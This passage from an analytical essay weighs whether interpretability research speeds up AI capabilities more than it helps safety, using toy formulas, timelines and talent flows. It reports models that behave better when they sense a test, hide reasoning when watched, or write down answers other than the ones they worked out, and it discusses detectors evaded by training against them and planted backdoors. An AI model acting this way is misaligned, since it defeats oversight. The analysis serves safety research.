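Agents would also change who reads the research. Most engineers never read most interpretability papers, which limits how many can exploit a finding, but a company could have its agents check every new paper for ways to improve its models. The share of capabilities researchers who could use a finding, 2% in the earlier example, would then matter less than the cost of testing it.

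It would be more useful to compare how much computing power each company gives to interpretability, other safety work and capabilities, but outsiders rarely have reliable figures. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the alignment of superintelligence, but Fortune reported in 2024 that the team had never received it.

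## Do safety value and capability value grow together?

Counts of people or computing power measure how much effort goes into interpretability today, but they don't show what will happen if the research starts to work much better. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan think safety value and capability value are likely proportional, because better tools would give better insights into both safety and capabilities.

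### The case for a single path

Lucius, a contributor to the post, thinks that to align a language model and detect deception in it, researchers probably need to know enough to write a model about as good as GPT-2 by hand in the programming language C, without any training. He argues that engineers found today's architectures mostly by poorly informed guessing, so there is little reason to think these designs are close to the best that current hardware and data allow. People who could write a network by hand would probably see how to build a much better one.

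A comment under the post, very probably also by Lucius, makes this point with a "tech tree", the strategy-game diagram of which technologies a player must unlock before others. The commenter doubts that the theory of neural networks has separate branches for building powerful AI and for aiming it at a goal, just as quantum mechanics has no separate branches for bombs and reactors. Some insights may help one purpose slightly more, but researchers often wouldn't find out which until years after publishing them.

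The nuclear comparison supports this view less than it seems to. When uranium atoms split, a little under 1% of the neutrons come out late, some many seconds afterwards. That delay gives operators time to control a reactor, but a bomb explodes before the late neutrons matter. So one finding in nuclear physics was very useful for control and nearly useless for weapons, even though reactors and bombs share the same basic theory.

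*Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023) also uses a tech tree, but in this one a technology unlocks faster when it is more strongly connected to its prerequisites. Whether research is good on balance then depends on where it sits in the tree that leads to superintelligence. A finding could be strongly connected to alignment and only weakly connected to capabilities.

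The commenter also thinks aiming a powerful AI is harder than building one, so anyone who solves alignment will probably have worked out how to build strong AI along the way. This claim is more pessimistic than proportionality, because it means early progress helps capabilities more than safety.

### A harmless record proves little

If S and A grow in proportion and every other term in the formula stays fixed, success makes the effect of the research larger but can't change its sign. The table shows two invented versions of the field. In both, S is 0.01 points today, each counterfactual share is 0.5, a month of lost preparation costs 0.2 points, and T and I are zero. The versions differ only in A, which is 0.03 months in one and 0.07 in the other.

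| | Lower acceleration | Higher acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration due to the field today | 11 hours | 26 hours |
| Net value today | +0.002 points | −0.002 points |
| Acceleration after a hundredfold improvement | 1.5 months | 3.5 months |
| Net value after a hundredfold improvement | +0.2 points | −0.2 points |

Nobody could tell from the field's record whether interpretability research had brought capabilities forward by 11 hours or 26. But that difference determines whether a hundredfold improvement would be very good or very bad.

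Interpretability tools may have been too weak to help engineers, as Hobbhahn and Chan allowed, and Amodei describes interpretability as behind AI as a whole. Weak tools could also explain the lack of safety results. A participant in the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* pointed out that people who are pessimistic about what mechanistic interpretability can do for safety should be equally pessimistic about what it can do for capabilities. It is inconsistent to blame the field's youth for its few safety results while treating its few capability gains as proof that it is harmless.

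The conclusion about the sign depends on strict proportionality, which is a lot to assume. In the post, Nanda claims only that the value for safety and the value for capabilities are "pretty correlated". Suppose that in the lower-acceleration version, a hundredfold increase in the safety gain came with a two-hundredfold increase in acceleration. The research would then lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.5 points through safety and raise it by 0.6 through acceleration, so a field that does good today would do harm if it succeeded. The fixed terms can also change the sign. If the effect through people were −0.01 points and did not grow, the same version would be slightly harmful now and clearly beneficial after a proportional improvement.

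### Olah's bet

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019, accepted that year that the benefit and the harm go together, but still expected the benefit to be larger. Evan Hubinger reported Olah's reasoning in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, a post he based on long discussions with Olah but presented as his own interpretation.

Engineers mostly improve networks by trying many changes and keeping whatever scores best. Olah hoped they would instead use interpretability tools to learn why a network works and how to improve it, an approach he called deliberate design. He thought the main question was whether this could beat automated methods such as neural architecture search, in which a program tests many designs.

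If deliberate design wins, capabilities advance faster, but the field also moves towards systems that people understand. Engineers who know why a system works should better understand how it could fail. Olah also expected attitudes to change. In his analogy, people who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not know what to worry about in a bigger bridge, whereas people who have seen a proper structural analysis will notice when one is missing.

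If deliberate design works less well than current methods, engineers will keep using those methods. Interpretability research then neither speeds up progress through design nor shifts the field. Its one remaining benefit is that researchers can use the tools to audit a finished model and discard it if it has learned something dangerous.

The probability of success therefore doesn't determine whether the design part of the bet is worth taking. Suppose the shift to deliberate design would lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 percentage point and the acceleration would raise it by 0.8, with the counterfactual shares already included. The design part then has a net benefit of 0.2 points if it works and none if it fails, so it is worth taking at any odds. If the acceleration would instead raise the probability of catastrophe by 1.2 points, the design part is harmful on balance. The odds affect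 whether the research is worthwhile only once we add auditing. In this second case, if auditing gives a benefit of 0.1 points whether or not deliberate design works, and deliberate design has a 30% chance of working, the research as a whole has an expected net benefit of 0.04 points.

The bet's biggest weakness is that it leaves out a third outcome, in which engineers take a few insights from interpretability but otherwise keep working by trial and error. That is roughly what happened with H3. The induction-head research suggested some test tasks, and the field went on working as before. In such a case, interpretability causes some acceleration but produces very little of the shift that was supposed to outweigh it.

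The bet also assumes that the understanding engineers need for design is the kind safety researchers need. But an engineer can know why a layer is good at recalling earlier tokens without knowing whether a model built from such layers is deceptive. A participant in the 2023 discussion said that someone could build a very powerful AI out of more understandable components and "you still don't understand the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities).

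### Interpretable models that perform worse

In his contribution to the post, Casper gives a reason to doubt that safety value and capability value grow together. He lists techniques that tend to make networks more interpretable but worse at their tasks, including adversarial training, compression, dividing a network into modules and forcing information through a narrow bottleneck. He allows for exceptions, such as tools for editing models and some architectures. He thinks it may be especially important to publish work where this trade-off exists.

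However, these techniques change the model, while Lucius was writing about what people learn from understanding one. Both could be right, since a bottleneck might make one network worse while the concepts it reveals help someone design a better one.

If a company adopted the weaker model in place of a more capable one, A might even be negative. But a company in a competitive market has little reason to adopt it, and if nobody does, S is close to zero as well.

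To avoid this problem, one participant in the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* proposed developing interpretable models that have little in common with the leading ones, so that improvements would not carry over. They suggested starting with spectral methods, a family of mathematical techniques that includes PageRank, Google's original way of ranking web pages. Another participant liked the idea but compared it to building a very safe campfire next to someone building a huge bonfire, because the safer route becomes irrelevant unless somebody also slows down the more direct routes to powerful AI.

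Some forum users draw the opposite conclusion and would welcome a modest capability gain from interpretability. They argue that companies will want to build interpretable systems if those systems are worth more money. If interpretability never improves performance, companies may remove whatever makes current models readable as soon as that is profitable, for example by having models reason internally instead of in written text. On this view, interpretability needs some capability value if companies are to use it for safety. That is plausible for interpretability built into a model's design, but much less so for auditing tools, which a company can apply to a finished model without changing its performance.

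### Research aimed at a model's values

The participant in the same discussion who judged interpretability harmful overall thought some of it was more harmful than the rest. Anthropic's research on transformer circuits explored how the architecture works in general, while the research behind activation additions was an attempt to understand models' values. If capabilities are easier to improve than alignment, most of the easy discoveries an unfocused researcher could make will be about capabilities. The participant therefore advised researchers to study values directly and worried about general advances such as a solution to superposition or a way to locate the optimisation algorithms inside a network.

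Mckernon and Shovelain make a similar distinction. They think working out an AI's values is much safer than working out its plans, because engineers can feed knowledge about plans back into the system to make it plan better. They also consider very narrow research fairly safe, such as Nanda's analysis of how a small network does modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock).

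The reasoning is sensible, but the evidence comes from only two research programmes. A topic that sounds relevant only to safety can also have other uses. One critic worried that if researchers worked out when language models show situational awareness (which includes knowing that they are AI systems and may be being tested), someone could use the findings to give models much more of it.

Defenders of exploratory research replied that it aims at a thorough understanding of networks, so it is unfair to judge it by how many specific safety problems it has solved. They also argued that targeted research is probably quicker at solving the problems it targets, while exploratory research is more likely to help with problems nobody has thought of yet. The second argument is stronger, because a deceptive model might cause trouble in a way no one had anticipated. But researchers who don't know which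 problem a finding will solve also can't predict much about its effect on capabilities.

Nanda's own team has since moved to more targeted research. His talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how the team gave up the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering networks and chose research it can test on concrete tasks related to safety problems in today's models. His stated aim was to have more impact, not to avoid helping capabilities. Still, if a leading team thinks targeted research is more effective, researchers may be able to improve the ratio of safety value to capability value without giving up much of the safety benefit.

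### Do understandable designs stay understandable?

Hobbhahn and Chan think capability gains from understanding may be safer because a breakthrough on superposition, for example, might make transformers easier to interpret as well as cheaper to run. In the formula, that safety benefit could offset some of the harm from a month of acceleration. But they expect that others would quickly combine or modify the new designs by trial and error, making them harder to interpret.

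James Payor describes this as a repeating pattern. Interpretability gives people some "slack" (understanding to spare), and capabilities researchers use it to build a better or larger network that nobody understands yet. As an invented example, suppose researchers can explain 20% of what a network does, and engineers use those explanations to build a network with twice as much going on inside it. If the old explanations still hold but researchers find no new ones, they can explain only 10% of the new network. They know as much as before, but the models in use are more opaque, and the speed-up in capabilities remains.

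The move away from pure attention is a mild example. Olsson and colleagues could describe an induction head by the tokens it attends to. Most layers in Kimi K3 instead keep a fixed-size memory, so researchers have to work out again how those layers recall earlier text. Payor admits that his own examples aren't great, and some of the old knowledge carries over. For example, another participant noted that people describe features in language models with ideas borrowed from vision models, where simple detectors feed into more complex ones.

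Olah was more optimistic about what happens as models improve. According to Hubinger, he thought that mediocre networks are hard to interpret because they lack the capacity to represent the right concepts and rely on confused ones. He had found InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue until models reached roughly human ability, after which their concepts would still be crisp but increasingly alien. If he was right, Payor's pattern is too pessimistic, because building better models also makes part of interpretability research easier, though only until around the level of ability where that help would matter most.

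### Using interpretability inside training

Recent evidence doesn't fit the view that safety value and capability value grow in strict proportion, or the view that they are unrelated. Potts lists several capability gains but says he still has no success story for safety. However, his broad definition of interpretability inflates the capability side, and capability gains are easier to see. Test scores show immediately when a classifier has improved, but a tool for detecting scheming models may go years without one to detect.

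Goodfire has come closest to trying Olah's idea. *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), a Goodfire essay by Thomas McGrath, criticises the usual cycle of training a model, testing it and adjusting the set-up. He wants to use interpretability tools during training to see what a model is about to learn from each example and choose which parts it keeps. In his illustration, a model trained on text of someone doing basic maths while talking like a pirate gets better at maths but also starts to talk like a pirate. The tools break the proposed change to the model into labelled parts, so that engineers can keep the maths and leave out the pirate talk.

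McGrath expects this approach to speed up learning from feedback in ordinary language, which is a capability gain, and to improve control over the values a model acquires, which is a safety gain. He says the same method makes both possible. In 2023, Nanda had similarly suggested using interpretability to improve training on human preferences, which he thought could easily advance both alignment and capabilities.

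Goodfire's first demonstration, published in February 2026 as *Features as Rewards*, aims to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. A probe looks for signs of hallucination in a model's internal activity, and training rewards the model according to the result. The model could learn to hide those signs and go on hallucinating, so *Features as Rewards* runs the probe on a frozen copy of the model. Training can't alter the copy's internals, so the model being trained can affect the probe only through the text it writes. McGrath reports that the method reduced hallucinations and that the probe could still detect them in the trained model.

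Fewer hallucinations make a model both more honest and easier to sell, so the two values rose together in this case. But the evidence is a company's account of its own product, and hallucination is much easier to target than deception by a capable model. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview for The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath and his colleague Dan Balsam agreed that the techniques were immature and probably shouldn't be used on the most advanced models yet.

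The same use of interpretability can also raise A while lowering S. Amodei and others hope to keep interpretability as an independent test, which works only if training hasn't taught the model to pass it. Hobbhahn and Chan warned in 2023 that companies might train against tools for detecting deception and end up with models that avoid only the kinds of deception the tools cover. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends research in this area, but its strongest concern is that leading companies may adopt such techniques to improve capabilities, breaking the safety tools in the process.

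An invented example shows how this could happen even if the training helps. Suppose 10% of new models are deceptive and an audit misses a tenth of those, so 1% of all models are deceptive and pass. Now suppose training against the detector halves the share of deceptive models to 5%, but the audit then misses half of them. The share that are deceptive and pass rises to 2.5%. The training would have lowered that share only if the audit had missed less than a fifth of the deceptive models. Whether interpretability helps safety here depends on how the company uses its tools, not just on how well it understands the model.

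McGrath imagines a language model, guided by a written constitution, monitoring what another model learns and selecting what that model should keep. A company could then gain the advantages of deliberate design without any engineer understanding the result, which would remove much of the shift Olah was betting on. Mckernon and Shovelain had already argued that making AI interpretable to humans is much safer than making it interpretable to AI.

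To address the problem of auditing, McGrath tentatively proposes using one set of interpretability tools for training and a different set for testing. The two sets could differ naturally, because training tools must use little enough compute to run constantly, while a company can take the time for a slow and thorough examination before release. But he concedes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent concepts. If a model learned to represent something in a way that the training tools missed, the testing tools might miss it for the same reason.

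## When the safety benefits and the capability costs arrive

The formula so far has treated safety gains and capability gains as if they came at the same time, but their order can determine whether the research does good or harm. An auditing tool does no good if a dangerous model arrives before the tool works. Engineers might adopt a better architecture within months, while a reliable test for deception could take years.

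### The same research with two deadlines

This example uses invented numbers. A research programme starts today. After six months, engineers can use one of its findings, which makes dangerous systems arrive one month earlier. After four years, the programme produces a safety tool. The tool lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points if it is ready when dangerous systems arrive, and does nothing if it is late. Losing a month of preparation raises that probability by 0.2 points, as before. Nobody else would have produced the finding or the tool.

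| | Systems due in year three | Systems due in year six |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tool ready in time? | No | Yes |
| Safety gain | 0 | 0.5 points |
| Cost of acceleration | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Net value | −0.2 points | +0.3 points |

A funder who considers only these two dates possible should support the programme if year six has a probability above 40%.

The assumption that a late tool does nothing is pessimistic. Systems that are dangerous in year three will probably still be dangerous in year four, and if people have avoided a catastrophe until then, they could still use the tool. With the earlier deadline, the programme breaks even if 40% of the risk the tool could remove is still ahead when it arrives. A late tool is worthless if the first dangerous system is expected to seize control within weeks, but if the risk is expected to be spread evenly over five years, the tool is worth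 almost 0.4 points and the programme is good on balance.

The research can also speed up dangerous systems so much that they arrive before its own tool is ready. Suppose the tool will be ready in four years and dangerous systems are due in four years and three months. If the programme's findings bring those systems forward by six months, they arrive three months before the tool. The programme has then added 1.2 points of risk and lost its safety benefit. Planners therefore have to compare the tool's completion date with the accelerated arrival date of dangerous systems.

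A more distant deadline can be worse, because some findings speed up all later research. Suppose a finding makes capabilities research 2% faster from month six onwards. Systems due in year three would then arrive about 0.6 months earlier, and systems due in year six about 1.3 months earlier. For systems due more than about eleven years away, the harm from the acceleration would exceed the 0.5 points the tool is worth. But if others would have made the same finding a year later, the programme is responsible for only one year of faster research, which brings systems forward by about a quarter of a month.

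### Would serious capability gains come first?

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, guessed that interpretability research was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected that if the field ever succeeded enough to matter strategically, it would start "stumbling across serious capabilities improvements before it saves us". He still supported the research and wanted the field to grow, though he thought it would have to become more private at some point.

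This differs from the claim that safety value and capability value grow together. If they did, a field halfway to its goal would already have delivered half of the safety benefit. For Soares to be right about the order, safety benefits must depend on reaching a threshold of understanding that capability gains don't require. An engineer can benefit from understanding one layer of a network, but a company that wants to know whether its model is plotting against it may need to understand nearly all of the model, since the plot could be in the part that nobody has explained.

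In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei argued, by contrast, that progress in interpretability is "not an all-or-nothing matter", because each advance makes it easier to look inside models and diagnose their problems. If that is right, some of the safety benefit arrives early, and the programme in the example should get some credit even if systems are due in year three.

Interpretability can look better the nearer dangerous AI is, because some of its safety uses arrive early. Suppose a probe is ready in six months, dangerous systems are due in eighteen months, and a new architecture inspired by the same research takes two years to reach leading models. The probe is ready in time, but the architecture comes too late to speed anything up. If dangerous systems were six years away, the architecture would have time to speed up AI progress as well. In the 2023 debate, 1a3orn preferred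 usable tools to a six-month delay for a similar reason, since tools that improve through everyday use start to help long before anyone has a complete theory.

The two sides disagree about whether a partly successful tool helps, and about how quickly safety and capability findings come into use. The limited evidence on speed somewhat favours the optimists. MacDiarmid and colleagues published their probe for planted triggers about three months after Hubinger and colleagues published the models that contained them. H3 appeared within a year of the induction-head paper, but very large models with related kinds of layer came only in 2025 and 2026, and those layers had other origins. But a probe for a flaw that researchers planted is a long way from a tool that a company can trust with a dangerous model. Interpretability has not yet produced a tool of that kind, and we can't say how long it would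 take.

The lag on the capability side may also change. One commenter on Soares's post doubted that interpretability would help capabilities much, because most advances besides scale had come from tinkering with architectures. Others replied that tinkering gets more expensive as models grow, so researchers might start looking to interpretability for ideas instead. The largest capability gains from interpretability would then come late, when models are already powerful.

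### Research that needs years in sequence

Soares made a more general argument about time in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). He was replying to researchers who defended their work by saying that it advanced alignment more than capabilities. In his toy model, aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be done in parallel in five-year chunks, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four 25-year chunks, and adding people does not shorten any of them.

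In this model, if advanced AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to solve alignment. Research that completes all 900 parallel person-years of work but brings AI forward by two years leaves only 24 years for the rest, and alignment fails. Such research does harm because no amount of other research can replace the two lost years, even though by most measures it looks excellent, doing 90% of the work for a small acceleration.

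Soares thought that research needing new theoretical concepts was mostly sequential, because a new generation of researchers may have to grow up with one idea before anyone can find the next. He thought that observing existing systems, including studying an AI's mind with good transparency tools, was easier to divide among many people. In 2023 he described interpretability as some of the best research that large numbers of people can approach incrementally. In his view, interpretability can be very productive while the acceleration it causes harms sequential research done by other people. An interpretability team that looked only at its own results would not notice this harm.

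The toy model has an odd implication when advanced AI is close. If AI is three years away and some of the necessary research takes 25, losing another month doesn't change whether that research finishes. The month matters only if a long slowdown could close the gap, or if the sequential research takes much less time than Soares supposed. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* (2025) lists as an open question whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of research that nobody can parallelise. Someone who thinks it does should worry less about interpretability bringing AI a month closer than about anything that makes a slowdown of many years less likely.

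AI systems that do research could also shorten the sequence by thinking faster than people. A system working at ten times human speed would do 25 years of sequential thinking in two and a half years. But it would have to be capable enough to do conceptual research and trustworthy enough for people to rely on its answer, and interpretability is one way people hope to check whether it is trustworthy.

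### Is a month lost early cheaper than a month lost late?

A finding that speeds up AI development by a month shortens whichever stage AI is in when engineers adopt it. If models are still weak then, the world has one month less with only weak models, but if they are almost dangerous, it loses one of its last months to prepare.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that time is worth much more later, when AI systems are more powerful. He expected technical work on AI risk to increase greatly as systems became risky, because researchers could study real failures in systems like the ones that worried them. He guessed that an extra day while AI systems are very powerful is worth about two days in 2023, and in many cases much more. For policy, he thought one day in 2023 was already worth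 far more than two days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times.

Christiano also thought that speeding up AI progress early partly slows it down later. He was writing about language model agents, which combine calls to a language model into a longer chain of actions. If companies neglect these agents now, easy improvements will pile up, and a later wave of investment will produce them all at once. Making the improvements now leaves fewer for later. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day in this way would slow it by half a day later, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days.

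Under his central guesses, the trade breaks even. The world loses one early day and regains half a late day, and a late day is worth twice as much as an early one. If the world regained 0.9 late days, the net gain would equal 0.8 early days, and if it regained none, it would lose the full early day. He was ambivalent about the result and strongly advised against speeding up agents as a way to improve safety.

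The argument applies only partly to interpretability. In a footnote, Christiano points out that the average amount of time given back across all kinds of progress must be zero, since speeding up everything by a day makes everything happen a day sooner. Areas with little investment give back more than average because they can expand easily later. He thought the amount was probably above zero for software improvements and well below zero for improvements in computing hardware. An architecture inspired by interpretability is a software improvement, so some of the time lost to it may be given back.

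An estimate must not count this twice. If others would have found the architecture later anyway, the counterfactual share f_c already includes the time regained. Christiano's argument adds that the early and late days have different values, so using a single c for both is wrong. In his example, the finding brings AI forward by half a day overall but does no net harm.

Soares's point about sequential research, where one idea has to come before the next, is the main reason to doubt that losing early months does little harm. A month lost at the beginning of such research delays the last step as much as a month lost near the end. Christiano's estimate suits research that improves when there are better models to study, as most interpretability research does, but it suits conceptual research much less well.

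Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, agrees with Christiano about the early period. He thinks slowing down in 2023 "made little sense" because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment risks would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Amodei runs a company that was building such models as fast as it could, so he has a motive to think that the speed did little harm. But Christiano made a similar argument when the outcome was still unknown.

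Amodei believes the situation has changed. He thinks current models offer plenty to study, and that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment. That implies a much larger c than the one in the examples. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 10% and eighteen more months would halve it. Each month is then worth about 0.28 points. In his Hinton Lectures of November 2026, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if developers took the fastest and easiest path. Neither he nor Amodei has endorsed this calculation, but someone who started from 50% and expected the same halving would value each month at about 1.4 points, seven times the 0.2 used so far. At that value, about 26 hours of acceleration would cancel a project's safety gain of 0.05 points, compared with a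 week at the earlier value.

The late months may also be hard to get. Christiano now wants developers to slow down immediately, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down more when it matters most. In an interview quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he says that if a company built a very powerful system and then delayed its release for safety reasons, someone might well steal the system or the techniques behind it. If a less careful group got the system this way, the delay could be worse than no delay. Companies therefore need the time before they have such a system to build the security that would let them stop later, a need that was less pressing in 2023.

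Others doubt that a year or two is the right amount. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, probably under an international agreement. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) worries about the opposite mistake, halting progress and then resuming it in a worse position, though he is more open to adjusting the speed as risks change. If Lifland is right, each month is a smaller share of the time needed, but extra time is useful over many more months.

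Because time is becoming more valuable, acceleration caused by interpretability research does more harm the later it happens. If the induction-head research sped up AI development in 2023, it removed a month, or more likely a few days, from a period when, on Christiano's and Amodei's view, there was little to study. The same acceleration in 2027 could do several times as much harm. The harm depends on when companies adopt an idea, so a paper from 2022 can still remove a month in 2027 if that is when someone finds a use for it.

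Companies' decisions can move the date by more than a typical interpretability finding would. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and will wait 14 days before using a new leading model to help improve the next one. One company's delay does not slow the field by as much, because competitors carry on. Even so, a researcher at such a company might do more to limit acceleration by influencing these decisions than by choosing a safer interpretability project.

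### When will interpretability be ready?

In 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His forecast was more cautious. He would bet strongly that within five to ten years, so between 2030 and 2035, researchers would have an "MRI for AI", a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models. In the same essay he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

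On those figures, the MRI would arrive at least three years after the earliest dates for the systems it is supposed to examine. Amodei saw this problem and proposed that the United States use export controls on chips to gain a lead of one or two years over China, then spend part of that lead on interpretability. Even a two-year slowdown would not close a gap of at least three years, but it could help if the more ambitious goal for 2027 were nearly within reach, if powerful systems came later than he feared, or if partial tools were already good enough to prevent some disasters.

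Amodei had some evidence that partial tools help. In an experiment at Anthropic, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. But while researchers had found over 30 million features (internal patterns that stand for recognisable concepts) in a medium-sized commercial model, Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, which would mean they had found about 3% or less.

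Anthropic has since begun using the tools to examine models before release. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025, the company's researchers found internal patterns that represented a situation as fake or suspicious. When they suppressed those patterns, some kinds of bad behaviour became more common, which suggests that the model had been behaving better because it treated the situation as a possible test. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes how researchers examined the model's internal features during episodes in which it worked out one answer but kept writing down another. In both cases the researchers already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain, which is a much easier task than detecting most problems, including those nobody has thought of.

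The need for such tools has grown faster than their reliability. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), Rodriguez says the two main ways to check whether a model is safe are to test its behaviour and to read its written reasoning. She reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Interpretability is not on her list of main checks. But if both checks are failing, even a mediocre look at a model's internals is worth more than when they worked, so S in the formula has gone up for an imperfect tool without any progress in interpretability.

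In September 2026, Amodei did not claim that the goal was close. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) quotes him as writing that people still understand only a tiny fraction of what goes on inside the models. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his four uses for the extra time as interpretability, alignment, testing and better-run operations, and describes current interpretability methods as limited. Barez and colleagues are unsure whether today's mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural methods handle badly. A year remains to meet the 2027 goal, but the public evidence fits the slower forecast better.

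Forecasts for dangerous systems have moved the other way. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a material risk within six to eighteen months. The newsletter *AI #194* (2026) reports that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo now expects AI research to accelerate explosively in 2027, but it also advises readers to be prepared for life to still be mostly normal in 2029. These are individual judgements, and Christiano stresses that no model or track record can put a reliable number on the risk. If they are roughly right, a programme whose first useful result is four years away seems to belong in the losing column of the table, unless developers slow down or much of the risk comes later.

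Cammarata's October 2026 claim that networks are "already clean" would matter most to this timing. For years, researchers had treated many neurons as mixtures of unrelated concepts. One famous neuron, found in an image model in 2017, responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata re-examined it with better tools and concluded that it detects V-shaped things. He now thinks that a neuron often controls which signals pass through to a region of the network, and that people were therefore wrong to expect each neuron to stand for a familiar object. He also thinks AI agents could do much of the analysis, which would make this some of the most parallelizable research there is.

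Nanda did not consider the result a significant update. There is also a gap between explaining neurons and using those explanations for safety. A convincing explanation of one neuron may be wrong, since a person can find something in common between almost any set of examples. Testing it would require checking whether it predicts what the neuron does on new inputs. Even a correct explanation of every neuron would not immediately show whether millions of them together amount to a plan to deceive. Cammarata had once given up on the field as too difficult, which makes his change of mind more interesting but doesn't show that he is right this time.

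If he is right, the tool in the example might take two and a half years instead of four. It would be ready before dangerous systems arrive in year three, and the programme's net value would rise from −0.2 to +0.3 points. But the same breakthrough would probably help engineers too, and if it brought dangerous systems forward by more than two and a half months, the gain would disappear.

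## Where trained people go: talent flows and field-building

A research project also trains people, and what they do afterwards can matter more than its findings. Someone who spends a year studying circuits may then spend ten years on safety research or on making a company's models more capable. For each person, the term T in the formula is the effect of their later work minus the effect of what they would have done without interpretability.

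Subtracting what would have happened anyway can remove most of the credit or blame. Suppose a machine learning student joins an interpretability project and later helps to train a leading model. The project did no harm if the student would have taken a similar job anyway. Otherwise, the company would probably have hired someone else, so the harm is only what the student contributed beyond what the next candidate would have. Safety organisations may find it harder to replace people. Ryan Kidd is co-executive director of MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. He thinks that without such programmes, junior researchers would move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails, while organisations would struggle to grow even with extra money.

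People move into and out of interpretability in four ways:

- Capabilities researchers take up interpretability. Safety gains a researcher and capabilities loses one, so this is the most clearly useful move.
- People from outside AI, such as physicists and mathematicians, take up interpretability. Safety gains a researcher, who also learns skills that AI companies pay well for.
- Interpretability researchers leave for capabilities work and take those skills with them.
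- Safety researchers choose interpretability over other safety work. This is good only if they do more for safety there.

### The case for recruiting academics

In his contribution to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, Nanda said he wanted mechanistic interpretability to be a large and thriving field, because the problem is very hard but offers many places to make progress. He thought "do no harm" was an unrealistically high standard, because a large field needs academics, including some who are excited about capabilities. He also thought the indirect effects of field-building were too hard to track to be worth worrying about. That is sensible for one researcher, but an organisation that trains dozens of people a year can at least ask where those people went afterwards.

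An academic at the University of Melbourne, commenting on the same post, compared interpretability research with the work people would otherwise do. The commenter argued that people with the skills for interpretability often have the skills for capabilities research too, and that academics and students will publish something in any case. The commenter had colleagues who published many papers at the big machine learning conferences, and expected that if they switched to interpretability, they would do it because it was interesting or high-status and would drift towards topics that also help capabilities. The commenter still considered that better than their current work.

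The size of the improvement depends on how useful the colleagues' old papers were to AI companies. MATS argued in 2023 that most capabilities researchers "do pointless stuff like image generation". If so, diverting one of them prevents very little acceleration. A professor who leaves a harmless computer vision topic to study how transformers store information might even help the companies more. The switch would then be good only because of the safety research the professor does.

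### Who grants the prestige?

James Payor objected to people wanting to make interpretability prestigious quickly. If the prestige comes from people who work on capabilities, he wrote, the field is "drinking from a poisoned well", since they will give most of the prestige to research that speeds up their own work. Students notice which papers lead to admiration and jobs, and choose their topics accordingly. A field could therefore drift towards capabilities even if nobody in it wants that.

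Nanda had a similar worry. He said he would be sad to see a field where making models better was the high-status thing to do. He judged research by how much it taught him about models, he said. So he and Payor disagreed mainly about whether a large field could keep its own standards.

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* extends the complaint to training programmes, arguing that many use preparing people for well-paid, prestigious jobs as a flawed proxy for reducing risk. It advises researchers to ask who will cite their work, not just whether they can imagine a good use for it. In a later review of the post, its author acknowledged commenters' other explanations for interpretability's popularity, including that it prepares people for ordinary machine learning jobs. That explanation is less sinister than commercial pressure, but it is also a reason to expect some of those people to end up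 in capabilities work.

Not all capabilities researchers admire interpretability. In 2025 Potts was still answering people who thought analysis was overrated and gathering evidence messily was more efficient than pausing for theory. This skepticism limits how much prestige interpretability researchers can gain from capabilities researchers, though it also fits Payor's view that capabilities researchers value understanding mainly when it improves a model.

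Commercial employers can change what interpretability researchers do without making them leave the field. A researcher who moves from a university to Goodfire is still an interpretability researcher, but the company may use their findings directly to train models. A survey that sorts people into "safety" and "capabilities" would not record that change.

### Does interpretability take people from better safety work?

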